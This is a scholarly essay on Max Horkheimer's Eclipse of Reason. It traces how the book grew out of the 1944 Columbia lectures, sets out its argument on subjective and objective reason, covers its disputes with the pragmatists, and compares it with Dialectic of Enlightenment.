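# Max Horkheimer's Eclipse of Reason and its relation to Dialectic of Enlightenment

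## How the book came out of Horkheimer's work with Adorno, 1941–1947

*Eclipse of Reason* is a short philosophical book by Max Horkheimer (1895–1973), a German philosopher who spent the Nazi years in exile, mostly in the United States. Oxford University Press published it in New York in the spring of 1947. Horkheimer asks whether reason can judge which ends are worth pursuing, or can only find the means to ends that people have chosen on other grounds. He thought that older philosophers had trusted reason to judge ends, but that by his own day little remained of it except the ability to find means. According to Horkheimer (1947), the critical thinking that dissolved superstition had always relied on concepts assumed to be adequate to things, and the "present crisis of reason" is the loss of confidence that any concept could be.

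From 1930 Horkheimer directed the Institute for Social Research in Frankfurt, the home of what was later called the Frankfurt School. Felix Weil, a Marxist with a family fortune, had funded the Institute, which opened in 1924. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer*, the Gestapo seized the building in 1933, Horkheimer went to Geneva, and in 1934 he moved to New York, where Columbia University housed the Institute. His closest collaborator in the 1940s was Theodor W. Adorno, a philosopher who also wrote extensively on music. Together they wrote *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, which is by far the more famous work, and readers have usually treated *Eclipse of Reason* as a postscript to it.

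Much of what is known about how the book was written comes from letters between Horkheimer and Leo Lowenthal, who ran the Institute's New York office and kept the correspondence. Schmidt (2007) uses them to reconstruct the story in *The Eclipse of Reason and the End of the Frankfurt School*. The letters contain many details about dates, editors and anxieties, but fewer about Adorno, who mostly appears when Horkheimer passes something on.

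### From planning society to criticizing reason

In the early 1930s Horkheimer attributed human misery to too little reason in how society was organized. Under capitalism, he argued, people look after their own property, nobody coordinates the results, and the needs of society as a whole are poorly met. "Materialism and Morality" (1933) proposed a socialist planned economy in which everyone would take part in "a consciously directed labor process".

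In 1937 Horkheimer named his approach critical theory: the study of society as a whole, with the aim of freeing people from the suffering it causes. Its method is immanent critique, or criticizing a society or a theory by the standards it claims for itself. Its main opponent was positivism, the doctrine that only the facts and methods of the sciences yield knowledge. But Horkheimer was already becoming less confident. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he now found fault with the formal character of scientific method, whereas earlier he had asked only for the sciences to be coordinated. He also doubted that the working class would see its own situation correctly, and warned that growing control over nature could end in "a new barbarism".

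Horkheimer's *The End of Reason* went further and looked for the fault in reason itself. The essay appeared in the last volume of the Institute's journal, in an issue dated 1941, though its preface is dated March 1942. In that *Preface* (1942), Horkheimer calls the essay and Adorno's companion piece on the American social critic Thorstein Veblen "the fruit of a joint effort of their authors". So the collaboration behind *Eclipse of Reason* was under way before either man had drafted a chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment*.

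Horkheimer begins with the history of philosophy. Reason had justified freedom, justice and truth, and the church fathers praised it as warmly as Voltaire did. But rationalists had also set tests for knowledge, such as clarity and distinctness. Sceptics and empiricists repeatedly applied these tests to the rationalists' own doctrines, and Mind, Will and Final Cause failed them. "Reason, in destroying conceptual fetishes, ultimately destroyed itself," he writes. It survived as a way of behaving, "the optimum adaptation of means to ends", as useful in modern war as in business. When dictators appeal to reason, he remarks, they mean that they have the most tanks and that others should be sensible enough to yield.

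He does not think that philosophers' arguments did this alone. In competitive society people had always used reason for self-preservation, to work out how they or their group could survive and gain advantage, and when to submit. Philosophers called reason universal, but it could be universal only if everyone's interests agreed, and in a divided society they did not. The poor had to give up their desires for the sake of a common good in which they had no share, and because they lacked reasons to do so, they had to be forced. Horkheimer therefore thinks the empiricists were right that no such universal reason existed, and the rationalists were right to hold on to the human solidarity that their concept of reason implied.

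Horkheimer then turns to the formal view of reason, as in John Locke, who had defined reason by its operations, such as ordering truths and drawing conclusions, whatever the goal. Horkheimer objects to this neutrality because such operations can serve any goal that self-interest supplies, which makes the choice between democracy and Fascism a matter of taste. Reason becomes "a kind of adding machine" that sorts data without regard to what the objects are in themselves. He traces this disregard to the market, where money had already made all things comparable.

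The essay also gives a sociological account of the self that self-preservation requires. Horkheimer holds that people's sense of being one individual, with a past and a future, depended on having property to keep and to leave to heirs. As monopolies displaced independent owners, people came to live from one task to the next, adjusting to whatever organization they belonged to. Fathers with no business to hand on lost their authority, and children took their standards directly from the crowd. Self-preservation, he writes, "has lost its 'self'". Horkheimer sees Fascism as a result of this history, since monopoly had already removed the restraints under which many small competitors had to deal with one another. He calls the Fascist order "Reason revealing itself as unreason" and rejects the idea that the Fascists were gangsters who broke into a healthy society from outside.

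Horkheimer still does not give up on reason. It remains "the faculty of calling things by their name", and people can use it to recognize and denounce injustice. Reason also lets them free themselves from nature's constraints, which entitles them to understand nature but not to dominate it. The essay ends with a choice between barbarism and freedom.

The philosophical half of this argument is better supported than the economic half. Horkheimer quotes Locke, Voltaire, Kant and others at length, but he only asserts the link between monopoly and the disappearance of the self. He also moves between Nazi Germany and industrial society in general without showing how far Nazi Germany can represent the rest.

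Scholars disagree about how sharply Horkheimer had broken with his earlier thought. Jürgen Habermas, the leading figure of the school's next generation, sees him in the 1940s turning against the reason on which he had based his earlier programme. Yamamoto's *The Formation and Development of M. Horkheimer's Critical Theory* (2025) places the radical turn in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and treats the essay as transitional, because in it Horkheimer still expected reason to understand an unjust reality and condemn it. The essay's closing pages support Yamamoto's reading, because Horkheimer now finds the fault in reason but still places his remaining hope there.

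### The Columbia lectures

Horkheimer left New York for the Los Angeles area in April 1941 to escape the Institute's administration and write a long-planned book on dialectical logic. Adorno followed in November. By the summer of 1942 the first chapter of their joint work was taking shape, and at the end of 1944 they distributed 500 mimeographed copies of the whole work as *Philosophische Fragmente* (the Fragments), an account of how enlightenment turns against itself. Herbert Marcuse, a colleague from the Institute, went through it twice and wrote to Horkheimer that there were too many passages he did not understand (letter quoted in Schmidt's *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment*, 1998).

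Columbia's philosophy department invited Horkheimer to lecture, possibly at the prompting of the theologian Paul Tillich, and in January 1943 he sent Lowenthal outlines for six possible series. Lowenthal chose "Society and Reason", the only topic that drew on the current work with Adorno. Horkheimer hoped the lectures would be "a popular version of some of our views". He gave the five lectures on successive Thursdays from 3 February 1944, in a seminar room that held at most sixty people, and later said he had written almost all of them between one Thursday and the next. Norbert Guterman and Joseph Freeman, who had both translated for the Institute, worked on his English.

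The audience also influenced the text. After the first lecture, a listener suggested that John Dewey's "philosophy of experience" offered a way out of the impasse Horkheimer had described. Horkheimer spent so much of the second lecture answering objections that he reached its announced subject only after the midpoint.

In August 1944 Horkheimer was still unsure whether to publish the lectures. Lowenthal reported in September that, according to the sociologist Robert Lynd, the university felt the Institute had not "come through in a big way", and Schmidt thinks the need for a visible publication may have persuaded Horkheimer to go ahead. By the autumn of 1945 Oxford had accepted the book and he was revising it. The table is based on Schmidt's comparison of the two versions.

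| Lecture, 1944 | Chapter, 1947 | What carried over |
|---|---|---|
| Reason as the basic theoretical concept of Western civilization | Means and Ends | Little beyond the contrast between formal and substantive reason |
| Civilization as an attempt to control human and extra-human nature | Conflicting Panaceas | A few points, which moved to the third and fourth chapters; this chapter has a separate origin |
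| The rebellion of oppressed nature and its philosophical manifestations | The Revolt of Nature | Some material, without the passages on German idealism |
| The rise and the decline of the individual | Rise and Decline of the Individual | Much of the text, with extensive revisions |
| The present crisis of reason | On the Concept of Philosophy | Much of the text, with extensive revisions |

### What changed on the way to the book

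The lectures had opened with European socialism. Horkheimer warned his listeners that the title "Society and Reason" might lead them to expect a list of society's irrational elements and a plan for overcoming them. That had been the socialist programme, and it belonged to an age of free markets and anarchic production. Since then, he said, "rationality has permeated human life" further than the older schools had foreseen. He was also judging his own writing of 1933, and the passage is the plainest statement of his change of mind, but he cut it from the book. Schmidt suggests two reasons. Horkheimer had long preferred to keep his political allegiances out of print, and only readers who had once shared the socialist hope would see the irony of a rational plan that had come true as a monstrosity.

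American philosophy took its place. Pragmatists judge ideas by their practical consequences, and Dewey was the most eminent living pragmatist. The first chapter discusses pragmatism at length because C. Wright Mills, then a young Columbia sociologist, read the manuscript for Oxford and asked for it. Horkheimer had known very little about the subject when he gave the lectures. After a burst of reading he told Lowenthal that he had "now the feeling to be an expert on it", and in the same letter he grouped pragmatism with a European positivism from before the First World War. The comparison suggests that he saw the Americans as an opponent he already knew, which left the chapter open to criticism from reviewers who knew Dewey better.

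The second chapter began as a reply to articles by Dewey, Sidney Hook and Ernest Nagel in the magazine *Partisan Review*. All three were naturalists, who held that philosophy needs no source of knowledge beyond nature and scientific inquiry. Horkheimer compared their position with neo-Thomism, the modern revival of the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas's philosophy, and criticized both. He wrote the piece in German before the lectures. Its translation led to a quarrel through the spring and summer of 1944, because Horkheimer blamed the slow and unsatisfactory results on the translator Benjamin Nelson's sympathy for Hook. Wright (2020) describes Horkheimer's encounter with Hook himself as full of tension and missed opportunities.

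In January 1946 Horkheimer made a last addition to *Eclipse of Reason*, inserting parts of his 1943 manuscript "On the Sociology of Class Relations" into the chapter on the individual. According to *Max Horkheimer and the Sociology of Class Relations*, he had written it in connection with *Dialectic of Enlightenment* and had asked Adorno, Marcuse and other colleagues for comments. Lowenthal worked in the final changes from a very long telegram and took the book manuscript to Oxford at the end of the month.

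### Adorno's share and Horkheimer's doubts

In the preface, Horkheimer says that he means to "present in epitome some aspects of a comprehensive philosophical theory" that he had developed over the previous few years "in association with Theodore W. Adorno". He does not say there who wrote which sentences. The letters show that he forwarded Adorno's suggestions for additions and alterations throughout January 1946. When the copy-editor wanted him to lead up to his thesis, he objected that there is no thesis "in dialectical reflections like ours". At least one passage, the complaint that concertgoers no longer grasp the objective meaning of Beethoven's *Eroica*, paraphrases Adorno's essays on musical listening. But Schmidt does not list the suggestions of January 1946, and Horkheimer alone gave the lectures and put his name to the book.

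The preface ends by thanking the Institute for "material assurance" and "intellectual solidarity", and its dateline places the Institute at Columbia in March 1946. Horkheimer had left Columbia out of the dateline, but Felix Weil read the proofs with him and protested, and Horkheimer restored it by telegram in October. By then the Institute had already cut its ties with the university.

Horkheimer always had doubts about the book. While dictating the lectures in January 1944, he compared a page of them with a page of his own German and told his friend Friedrich Pollock that "it is almost a crime". In December 1945 he wrote to Pollock that what mattered was "the development of a positive dialectical doctrine", which was still unwritten, and not an English version of old thoughts for outsiders. He and Adorno were discussing that sequel in October 1946, while *Eclipse of Reason* was in proof.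 Crane has translated these conversations in *Rescue of the Enlightenment (October 1946)*.

Horkheimer's most serious doubt was that the book opposed nature to spirit, and object to subject, too directly. On 10 January 1946, with the book due, he wrote to Lowenthal that this made his and Adorno's philosophy look "much too static and dogmatic". The two had accused neo-Thomists and positivists of stopping at isolated, contradictory concepts, and critics could now easily say the same of their own work. He wanted the last chapter to fill this gap.

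Philip Vaudrin, an editor at Oxford, proposed the title *Eclipse of Reason* after Horkheimer had considered *The Agony of Reason* and *Objective and Subjective Reason* and settled for a while on *Twilight of Reason*. The *New York Times* announced publication on 8 May 1947, about a month after copies had begun to reach Horkheimer's friends. By then Horkheimer had found a "distorting error" on the jacket, in a sentence that blamed industrial civilization for undermining the concepts that once stood for objective truth. Schmidt guesses that Horkheimer objected because the sentence made the book sound like a simple defence of objective reason, the old belief in an order in reality that shows which human ends are reasonable.

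## Subjective and objective reason, and how reason became formal

### What "reasonable" means

Horkheimer begins the first chapter, "Means and Ends", with an ordinary man who is asked to explain what reason is. He hesitates because the word seems to need no explanation. When pressed, he answers that reasonable things are useful things, and that any reasonable person can decide what is useful to him. On this view, his actions are reasonable because of his ability to classify, infer and deduce, whatever he is thinking about. Horkheimer calls this ability subjective reason because it belongs to the thinking subject, not because it is biased or emotional. It amounts to working out how likely various outcomes are and choosing suitable means to an end that is already settled.

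People who reason in this way take their ends for granted. If they examine an end at all, they ask whether it serves the self-preservation of a person or of the community on which that person depends. In Horkheimer's example of a traffic court, a judge who asks whether someone drove reasonably is asking whether the driver did everything possible to protect life and property and to obey the law. Nobody asks whether life, property and law deserve protection. On this view, one aim can be more reasonable than another only if both serve a third aim, which makes them means.

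Philosophers from Plato and Aristotle through the medieval scholastics to the German idealists had a different concept, which Horkheimer calls objective reason. They held that reason exists in nature, in institutions, and in relations between people and between classes, as well as in the mind. They tried to describe an order of all beings, including human beings and their aims, and they judged a life by how well it fitted that order. They treated the calculation of means as only a limited part of reason. Living by this order did not require people to give up their own interests. In the *Republic*, Plato tries to prove that whoever lives by objective reason also lives happily.

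Horkheimer gives an everyday example of objective reason, a child about to drown. He thinks the situation calls for a definite action, whatever the onlooker's interests, although a wider order may sometimes require something else. The example describes the experience well, but someone who thinks values are subjective can explain that experience by the sympathy most people feel for children. Horkheimer relies on the reader's familiarity with such cases and does not rule this explanation out.

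Later writers have often restated the distinction in weaker terms. *A Critique of Instrumental Reason in Economics* (1995) defines using objective reason as reflecting on one's goals and trying to determine which preferences one ought to hold. This definition is easier to accept than Horkheimer's because it leaves out his claim that there is an order in reality. People can examine their preferences without believing in such an order, as Dewey thought they should.

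### How the criticism of myth reached reason itself

Horkheimer argues that objective and subjective reason were both present from the start, and that the subjective side gradually came to dominate. Even the Greek word *logos*, which philosophers used for the rational order of the world, comes from a verb meaning "to say", and speaking is something individuals do.

Individual thinkers dispelled superstition by showing that people had invented the gods and spirits they feared. To do this, they needed concepts that they took to be true of the world. The Pythagoreans developed a theory of numbers from myths about the stars, and Plato's school turned it into the theory of ideas, which are eternal patterns that the mind discovers rather than makes. Horkheimer points out that these ideas kept some of the old gods' privileges, since they were immortal and stood above human beings as models. In his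 account, Socrates criticized the sacred traditions of Athens and died for it, but he also fought the Sophists, whose reasoning served personal and professional interests.

Later critics applied the same treatment to the philosophers' concepts. If people invented the spirit in the river, a critic can ask whether they also invented justice. Horkheimer's best example is Voltaire, in *Reason Against Itself*, a lecture to the American Philosophical Association in December 1946. Voltaire expected science to defeat superstition. He also believed that God had given everyone a principle of universal reason, as he had given feathers to the birds, and that it appeared in feelings of justice and pity. Horkheimer thinks these beliefs are incompatible. Nobody can follow Locke about knowledge and Leibniz about ethics for long, because the scientific thinking that Voltaire admired uprooted Plato's ideas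 "no less efficiently than Plato undermined Homer's gods".

Religion survived the formalization of reason better than philosophy did. Shea (2021), in *Postmetaphysical Conundrums*, quotes *Eclipse of Reason* on the philosophers of the Enlightenment: "in the end what they killed was not the church but metaphysics". Horkheimer explains that people who hold the subjective view can treat religion and science as separate fields, so that neither is judged by the other's standards. Believers in objective reason cannot accept this separation, because they hold that there is one truth about the world and so have to accept or reject what a religion teaches. In the lecture, Horkheimer compares the separation to an office where religion and science have separate drawers of the filing cabinet and metaphysics has gone into the closet.

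Horkheimer calls this result the formalization of reason. Concepts such as justice, equality, happiness and tolerance lose their rational content, and reason keeps only its procedures. People still pursue these ideals, and constitutions still contain some of them, but nobody can appeal to reason to confirm them. Horkheimer writes that, to the modern intellectual, saying justice is better than injustice sounds as meaningless as saying red is more beautiful than blue.

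This account shows how criticism could spread from gods to moral concepts, but not that it had to. A person can reject river spirits because they aren't needed to explain the river, and still think that justice is a different kind of concept because it was never meant to explain how anything behaves. Rejecting justice on the same grounds requires assuming that concepts can be true only if they help people predict and influence events. Horkheimer attributes this assumption to modern science and its philosophers, and his history of reason depends heavily on it.

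### Formal and instrumental

Horkheimer distinguishes two aspects of subjective reason. Positivists stress the formal aspect, that the rules of reasoning hold whatever the reasoning is about. Pragmatists stress the instrumental aspect, that people reason to serve purposes that come from elsewhere. Reasoning can have one aspect without the other. A proof in pure logic may be useless, and a fisherman's rule of thumb may be useful without being formal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that one might therefore question the link between them. It explains the link by saying that Horkheimer and Adorno think formal thinking aims to make nature calculable, and that they equate what is calculable with what is usable.

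In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer argues that concepts have become abbreviations for the features that several things share, and that they save labour as industrial machines do. Mathematicians, for example, can carry out long operations without performing every act of thought behind the symbols. Horkheimer grants that industry could not expand without such shortcuts, but he objects when people think in no other way, because they then accept results they have not thought through. They also come to treat words purely as tools, which he believes has revived an old magical fear of words. If every statement is an instrument for doing something, every statement may be dangerous, and people must answer for whatever they say or fail to say.

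Calculating the best means to an end does not settle whether the end is good, as an example that is not Horkheimer's shows. A planner has to send a convoy by one of two routes, with a 0.8 chance of arrival by the first and a 0.6 chance by the second. If arrival is worth V to the planner and failure is worth nothing, the routes have expected values of 0.8V and 0.6V, so the first is better for every positive V. The ranking is the same whether the cargo is medicine for a hospital or poison for a town's wells. The planner could add the townspeople's survival to the calculation, which might then count against sending the poison. But the planner would first have to decide that their survival matters, and that does not follow from the two probabilities.

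The British philosopher Bertrand Russell accepted this consequence for ethics. Horkheimer quotes Russell's 1944 reply to his critics, where Russell says a judgement of fact can be true whatever anyone thinks about it, but he sees no property "analogous to 'truth'" in an ethical judgement. Russell also wrote, "What is horrible I will see as horrible." Horkheimer admires this as "the courage of inconsistency". To be consistent, Horkheimer argues, Russell would have to admit that there are no horrible actions and that the evil he sees is an illusion.

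That goes too far. Someone who thinks that ethical judgements express attitudes can still be horrified by cruelty and act to stop it. They need not call the horror an illusion, since on this view there was never an ethical fact to be mistaken about. Russell does give up the claim that a person who approves of cruelty is mistaken, and Horkheimer's political argument depends only on this weaker point.

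In a footnote, Horkheimer says that his distinction between subjective and objective reason resembles "to a certain degree" the one that followers of the sociologist Max Weber drew between functional and substantial rationality. But he thinks that Weber himself had no concept of a rationality by which people could tell one end from another. If people's drives, intentions and final decisions are irrational from the outset, he argues, even "substantial" reason can only relate other things to them, so it too is functional. Horkheimer credits Weber and his followers, especially Karl Mannheim, with explaining much of the social side of the shift to subjective reason, such as the growth of bureaucracy. But he thinks Weber's pessimism about rational action furthered that shift by encouraging philosophers to stop trying to say what human beings should aim at.

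### The case of dictatorship

Horkheimer then asks what happens to democracy when its principles have no rational basis. In the free-market period, he writes, many people accepted institutions based on human rights because they were a good instrument for controlling the government and keeping the peace. If powerful economic groups now find a dictatorship more useful and have a real chance of setting one up, "no objection founded on reason can be opposed to their action", and they would be foolish not to try. Others can warn them that the plan may endanger their own interests, but cannot tell them it violates truth or reason. The statement that dictatorship is bad becomes "rationally valid only for those who are not its beneficiaries".

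Majority rule does not solve the problem. Without a rational foundation, the democratic principle depends on what people take their interests to be, which Horkheimer thinks economic forces determine. A majority may therefore support a tyranny. He adds that Thomas Jefferson also feared "the tyranny of the legislatures."

The conclusion follows if all reasons are reasons of self-interest. But an account of reason can be correct and still have alarming consequences, so the argument shows what people lose by accepting the subjective view without refuting that view. Horkheimer also gives no evidence that people stop defending democracy when they lose its philosophical foundation. By his own description, Russell had given up that kind of foundation and remained a humanist.

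### Science and Thomism as remedies

In the second chapter, "Conflicting Panaceas", Horkheimer considers two groups who thought they had a cure. The naturalists wanted people to trust scientific method in questions of value as well as of fact. Hook (1943) took the title *The New Failure of Nerve* from the classicist Gilbert Murray, who had used the phrase "failure of nerve" for the Greek world after 300 B.C., when people despaired of patient inquiry and longed for infallible revelation. Hook thought his own contemporaries were losing their nerve in the same way. In the article, which opened the *Partisan Review* (1943) series, he calls the attack on scientific method "a flight from responsibility", arguing that the attackers want to be free to believe whatever voice speaks to them.

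Horkheimer replies that people who make science the only authority rely on a principle of their own, that truth and science are identical, and have not justified it. They also need to explain why they count certain procedures as scientific. Until they do, nobody can tell whether Hook's confidence in scientific method is "a blind belief or a rational principle". Neo-Thomists also rely on self-evident principles, but they know it, while positivism is, in Horkheimer's words, "completely naive" on this point. He objects that positivists do what they attack others for doing, not that relying on such principles is a fault in itself.

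The argument is strong against anyone who holds that only scientific statements can be true, since no experiment could establish that claim. It is weaker against Hook, who could defend scientific method by comparing its record with that of revelation, without making any claim about truth in general. But a good record in prediction would not show how far the method applies to values. Horkheimer also doubts that working scientists are free enough to serve as society's final authority. They compete under strict supervision, which he thinks suits the production of baby foods, explosives and propaganda methods better than it suits thought.

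Horkheimer also rejects the neo-Thomists' project, although their wish to restore an order of ends might make them seem like allies. He writes that "artificial renaissances" distort old doctrines most when they keep most closely to the letter, since "truth is forged in an evolution of changing and conflicting ideas". In the 1946 lecture, he also argues that industrial life has cut people off from any direct belief in eternal principles. If leaders try to revive such beliefs, the masses can accept them only through "mass hypnosis" and will hold them with fanaticism. He had Germany and other Fascist states in mind. He also notices that defenders of religion now praise its contribution to civilization more than the truth of its doctrines. They have thereby adopted subjective reason's standard of usefulness, and he concludes that "there is no intellectual way back".

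This objection works against people who recommend a faith because society needs one, but not against a Thomist who recommends Aquinas because they think Aquinas was right. Horkheimer would have to answer the Thomist's arguments directly.

### A mutual critique

In the last chapter Horkheimer proposes a "mutual critique" of the two concepts of reason, a phrase that Schmidt and the book's first reviewers repeat. He does not ask for a return to objective reason, and he writes in the first chapter that "reason has never really directed social reality". He also distrusted the old philosophical systems. In a 1933 essay that Shea quotes, he complained that ruling and ruled classes alike had presented their particular needs as universal requirements grounded in the nature of the world. By the 1940s he believed that metaphysicians had also taken part in the domination of nature.

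Each concept is supposed to correct the other. Critics learn from subjective reason that supposedly eternal orders have a history and often serve somebody's interests. They keep from objective reason the demand that people judge their ends, and the belief that truth is more than usefulness. Shea describes the resulting task for philosophy as two kinds of negation. Philosophers show that supposedly eternal systems depend on their time, and they measure a culture's basic ideas against its social reality. If a constitution promises equality, for example, a philosopher can ask how far the society falls short of that promise, without deriving equality from the order of the universe or dismissing it as a matter of taste. This is the immanent critique of Horkheimer's earlier work, and commentators have disputed whether it gives him a standard to judge by.

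John R. Everett, a Columbia philosopher, was unimpressed when he reviewed the book in *The Journal of Philosophy*. According to Schmidt, Everett thought Horkheimer wanted only what "most balanced philosophers" had always wanted, the best of both rationalism and empiricism. Everett's reading makes the proposal sound more like a compromise than it is. Horkheimer thinks subjective and objective reason each mislead people when taken alone, and he does not expect to combine their sound parts into a finished doctrine.

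### Dewey's reply

Everett's more serious objection was to Horkheimer's treatment of Dewey. Schmidt reports that Everett found it "particularly inappropriate" because it ignored Dewey's "forthright social philosophy", which rested on an ethic of self-realization and led to a "new individualism". If Everett is right, Dewey did not leave the choice of ends to whoever is in charge.

Dewey held that people can test ends by inquiring into their conditions and consequences. In his view, people adopt an end to fix a situation that has gone wrong. Their choice depends on beliefs about what the end requires, what they must give up for it and what will follow from it, and inquiry can show that these beliefs are false. A town that wants a dam may learn that the reservoir would flood the best farmland and fill with silt within twenty years. The townspeople may then stop wanting the dam, rather than just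 look for a cheaper way to build it. An achieved end also becomes a condition of what people do next, so they can always ask what it leads to.

This challenges Horkheimer's premise that people can compare two aims only if both serve a third and higher one. For Dewey, people need no highest aim because they can test each of their ends against the others, much as scientists test a hypothesis against results they already accept, without first proving everything. In his article, Hook similarly judges claims about the "world of value", like claims about fact, by what they lead to in experience. To judge a dictatorship by this method, people would have to investigate how it affects everyone who lives under it, including their freedom to discover and correct the government's mistakes.

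Everett also complained that Horkheimer classed everyone who disagreed with him as a positivist or neo-positivist. The book's history lends this some support. According to Schmidt, Horkheimer's answer to the listener who had recommended Dewey at Columbia likened Dewey's philosophy to Henri Bergson's and repeated objections he had already made to Bergson. Schmidt thinks Everett was settling old scores, but that does not make the complaint wrong. Everett conceded that one might fairly criticize the naturalists for not yet having theories of value that met the needs of the time.

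The charge that pragmatists reason only about means is therefore false of Dewey, though a narrower charge stands. Inquiry can establish what a dictatorship does to its victims, but this counts against the dictatorship only for people who care about the victims or need the freedoms it destroys. A profiteer who knows all the consequences and accepts them has made no mistake that more inquiry would reveal. Dewey's defenders can answer that few people are like this, and that no philosopher has an argument that would move those who are. That answer applies to Horkheimer too, because a critic who exposes the gap between a society's ideals and its practice can embarrass only people who profess the ideals.

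Horkheimer and Dewey are therefore closer than the first chapter suggests, since both want people to examine their ends and neither relies on an eternal order. They differ most over evidence. Horkheimer wants critics to "see through the notion of fact itself", which means asking how a society produces the facts its members observe. If workers say they are content with jobs that have left them wanting little else, a follower of Dewey can count their contentment in favour of the jobs. Horkheimer would first ask how they came to want so little. Dewey could ask this too, but Horkheimer thinks criticism has to begin with that question.

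## What the book shares with Dialectic of Enlightenment and where they differ

### Myth and enlightenment

In Horkheimer's own explanation, people come to want so little because they had to control their desires in order to control nature. He had worked this out with Adorno. In *Dialectic of Enlightenment*, Horkheimer and Adorno (1947) use "enlightenment" for the whole advance of thought since prehistory, not only for the eighteenth-century movement. They argue that people wanted to stop fearing nature and become its masters, and that the effort has ended in a new barbarism. They sum up the critical part of their first chapter in two theses: "Myth is already enlightenment, and enlightenment reverts to mythology."

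That chapter, *The Concept of Enlightenment*, contrasts myth with an older stage of magic. Magicians imitated a particular demon to frighten or placate it, and they had no notion of nature as a single system. Myth-tellers named things, explained where they came from, and replaced the local spirits with a hierarchy of gods, in which Zeus controlled the daytime sky and Apollo guided the sun. They were already trying to explain and order events, as scientists later would.

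The second thesis starts from a process that Horkheimer also describes in *Eclipse of Reason*, in which critics of superstition went on to dissolve ideas such as justice. Horkheimer and Adorno add that these critics ended up with something very like the fate they had abolished. In myths, people cannot escape a cycle of guilt and retribution. Scientists explain each event as a repetition, one more instance of a law, and people who accept nothing but established facts come to think their own society cannot be changed either. The comparison fits science badly, because someone who knows why a river floods can build a dyke, whereas Oedipus cannot use the oracle to avoid what it foretells. It fits society better, because people do talk about unemployment and war as if no one could prevent them.

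### Odysseus, Kant and Sade

Horkheimer and Adorno develop the theses in two excursuses. *Language, Mythology, and Enlightenment* suggests that Adorno was mainly responsible for the first, on Homer's *Odyssey*. In January 1939 he had tried the idea on Oedipus, who defeats the Sphinx by finding the one word, "man", that covers all the creatures in her riddle. Odysseus suited the argument better because he has to preserve his identity through a series of temptations.

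The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Odysseus notices that his rowers don't have to hear the song and that he is free to have himself tied up. He stops their ears with wax, has them bind him to the mast, and listens as they row past. He survives only by making sure he cannot do what he most wants. His cunning illustrates the first thesis, since a hero of myth is already calculating like a merchant. His self-denial illustrates the second, because he escapes the old powers' demand for sacrifice by sacrificing part of himself. When he tells the Cyclops that his name is "Nobody", he saves his life by denying that he is anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes this as a metaphor for people who treat their own desires as instruments and so lose any strong sense of self.

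A poem can illustrate such a self, but it is poor evidence that human selves began this way. Horkheimer and Adorno also drew on anthropologists, especially Marcel Mauss, which gives their account of magic some support. They base the step from magic to the modern individual mostly on their reading of Homer.

The second excursus pairs Immanuel Kant with the Marquis de Sade, whose heroine Juliette commits her crimes calmly and methodically. Kant thought that people act morally when they follow a law of reason rather than their inclinations, but Juliette masters her inclinations too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the participants in Sade's orgies follow an order so rigorous that it takes precedence over pleasure, and that they subjugate other people to it. Horkheimer and Adorno conclude that a purely formal reason, which requires only consistency and self-command, provides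 no fundamental argument against murder. They credit Sade and Nietzsche with saying so openly.

A Kantian can reply that the moral law also requires people to treat one another as ends and never merely as means, which Juliette does not do. The excursus's argument therefore works against Kant only if he cannot derive respect for persons from the form of a law, and philosophers still dispute whether he can. The argument is more convincing against anyone who reduces reason to rules of inference. Horkheimer makes the same argument about dictatorship in *Eclipse of Reason*.

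### The revolt of nature and the empty self

In the third chapter of *Eclipse of Reason*, "The Revolt of Nature", Horkheimer repeats much of the argument that *Dialectic of Enlightenment* makes through the story of Odysseus, but without referring to Homer. He argues that to control nature on a large scale, some people have to command the labour of others, and everyone involved has to suppress wishes that would interfere with the work. The history of efforts to subjugate nature is therefore also "the history of man's subjugation by man". His philosophical example is René Descartes, who placed the ego outside nature and gave it the task of governing the passions so that they would not bias its judgements.

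Once people stop believing that reason can set goals, they cannot say what this control is for or when they have enough of it. Horkheimer thinks that planning now reaches a person's "most hidden impulses", which used to be private. He tells the story of a boy who looks up at the sky and asks his father what the moon is supposed to advertise.

Horkheimer describes people who are too weak to resist the world as it is and therefore identify with whatever is strongest in it, such as "the race, fatherland, leader". They never really accept the restraints of civilization, and their suppressed impulses "lead a devious undercover life". Fascist leaders exploited their resentment by letting them rage, but only at chosen victims, so that the revolt against repression strengthened the repressors. Stubenrauch (2026) describes a related process, in which people become so integrated into capitalist society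 that it seems to them an unchangeable second nature, until democratic freedoms collapse.

This helps explain how a technically advanced country could produce so much frenzy. But Horkheimer says industrial work suppresses people's impulses everywhere, and Fascists took power in only some industrial countries. He would need further causes, such as defeat in war or weak parliaments, to explain the difference. He also does not support a return to nature. He thinks that people who glorify instinct help the Fascists, and that the only way to help nature is to free independent thought, nature's seeming opposite.

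The fourth chapter, "Rise and Decline of the Individual", follows the same process within the self. Shea explains that for Horkheimer the ancient Greeks also had to restrain themselves, but they believed their restraint served a city in which they could realize themselves. People now restrain themselves only to survive, by making themselves useful to the economy. In Shea's example, nobody seriously considers spending a lifetime cycling around the world, because this is useful to no one. As in *The End of Reason*, Horkheimer concludes that "there is no self to preserve".

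This cannot be literally true, because someone has to be there to suffer the loss. Horkheimer qualifies the claim elsewhere in the book, writing that "there are some forces of resistance left within man". He ends the chapter with the people who suffered and died resisting terror in the concentration camps, whom he considers the real individuals of his time.

### A popular version or a separate argument

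The two books had very different readers. When Horkheimer asked for the names of famous writers who might recommend the Fragments to publishers, Lowenthal answered that Aldous Huxley did not read German "and Joyce is dead". Some of the Fragments' difficulty was deliberate. In their preface, Horkheimer and Adorno call "false clarity" another name for myth, because they think writers who stick to familiar language reinforce the existing order. *Eclipse of Reason*, by contrast, offers definitions and everyday examples. The sociologist Paul Lazarsfeld, who had long urged Horkheimer to write more accessibly, told him that he had "never so clearly understood before some of your basic ideas".

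The books also differ in subject matter. Horkheimer and Adorno begin with magic and Homer and devote long chapters to the film and radio industry and to anti-Semitism. In *Eclipse of Reason*, Horkheimer is mostly concerned with philosophers, from Plato to Dewey. Shea regards it as a distinct work partly because Horkheimer ties the crisis of reason to the history of metaphysics, a connection Shea finds missing from the joint book. Shea overstates the difference, since *The Concept of Enlightenment* traces Plato's Forms back to the gods of Olympus and describes how later critics dismissed them as superstition. But metaphysics is one stage in a long process there, while in *Eclipse of Reason* its collapse leaves people unable to judge their ends.

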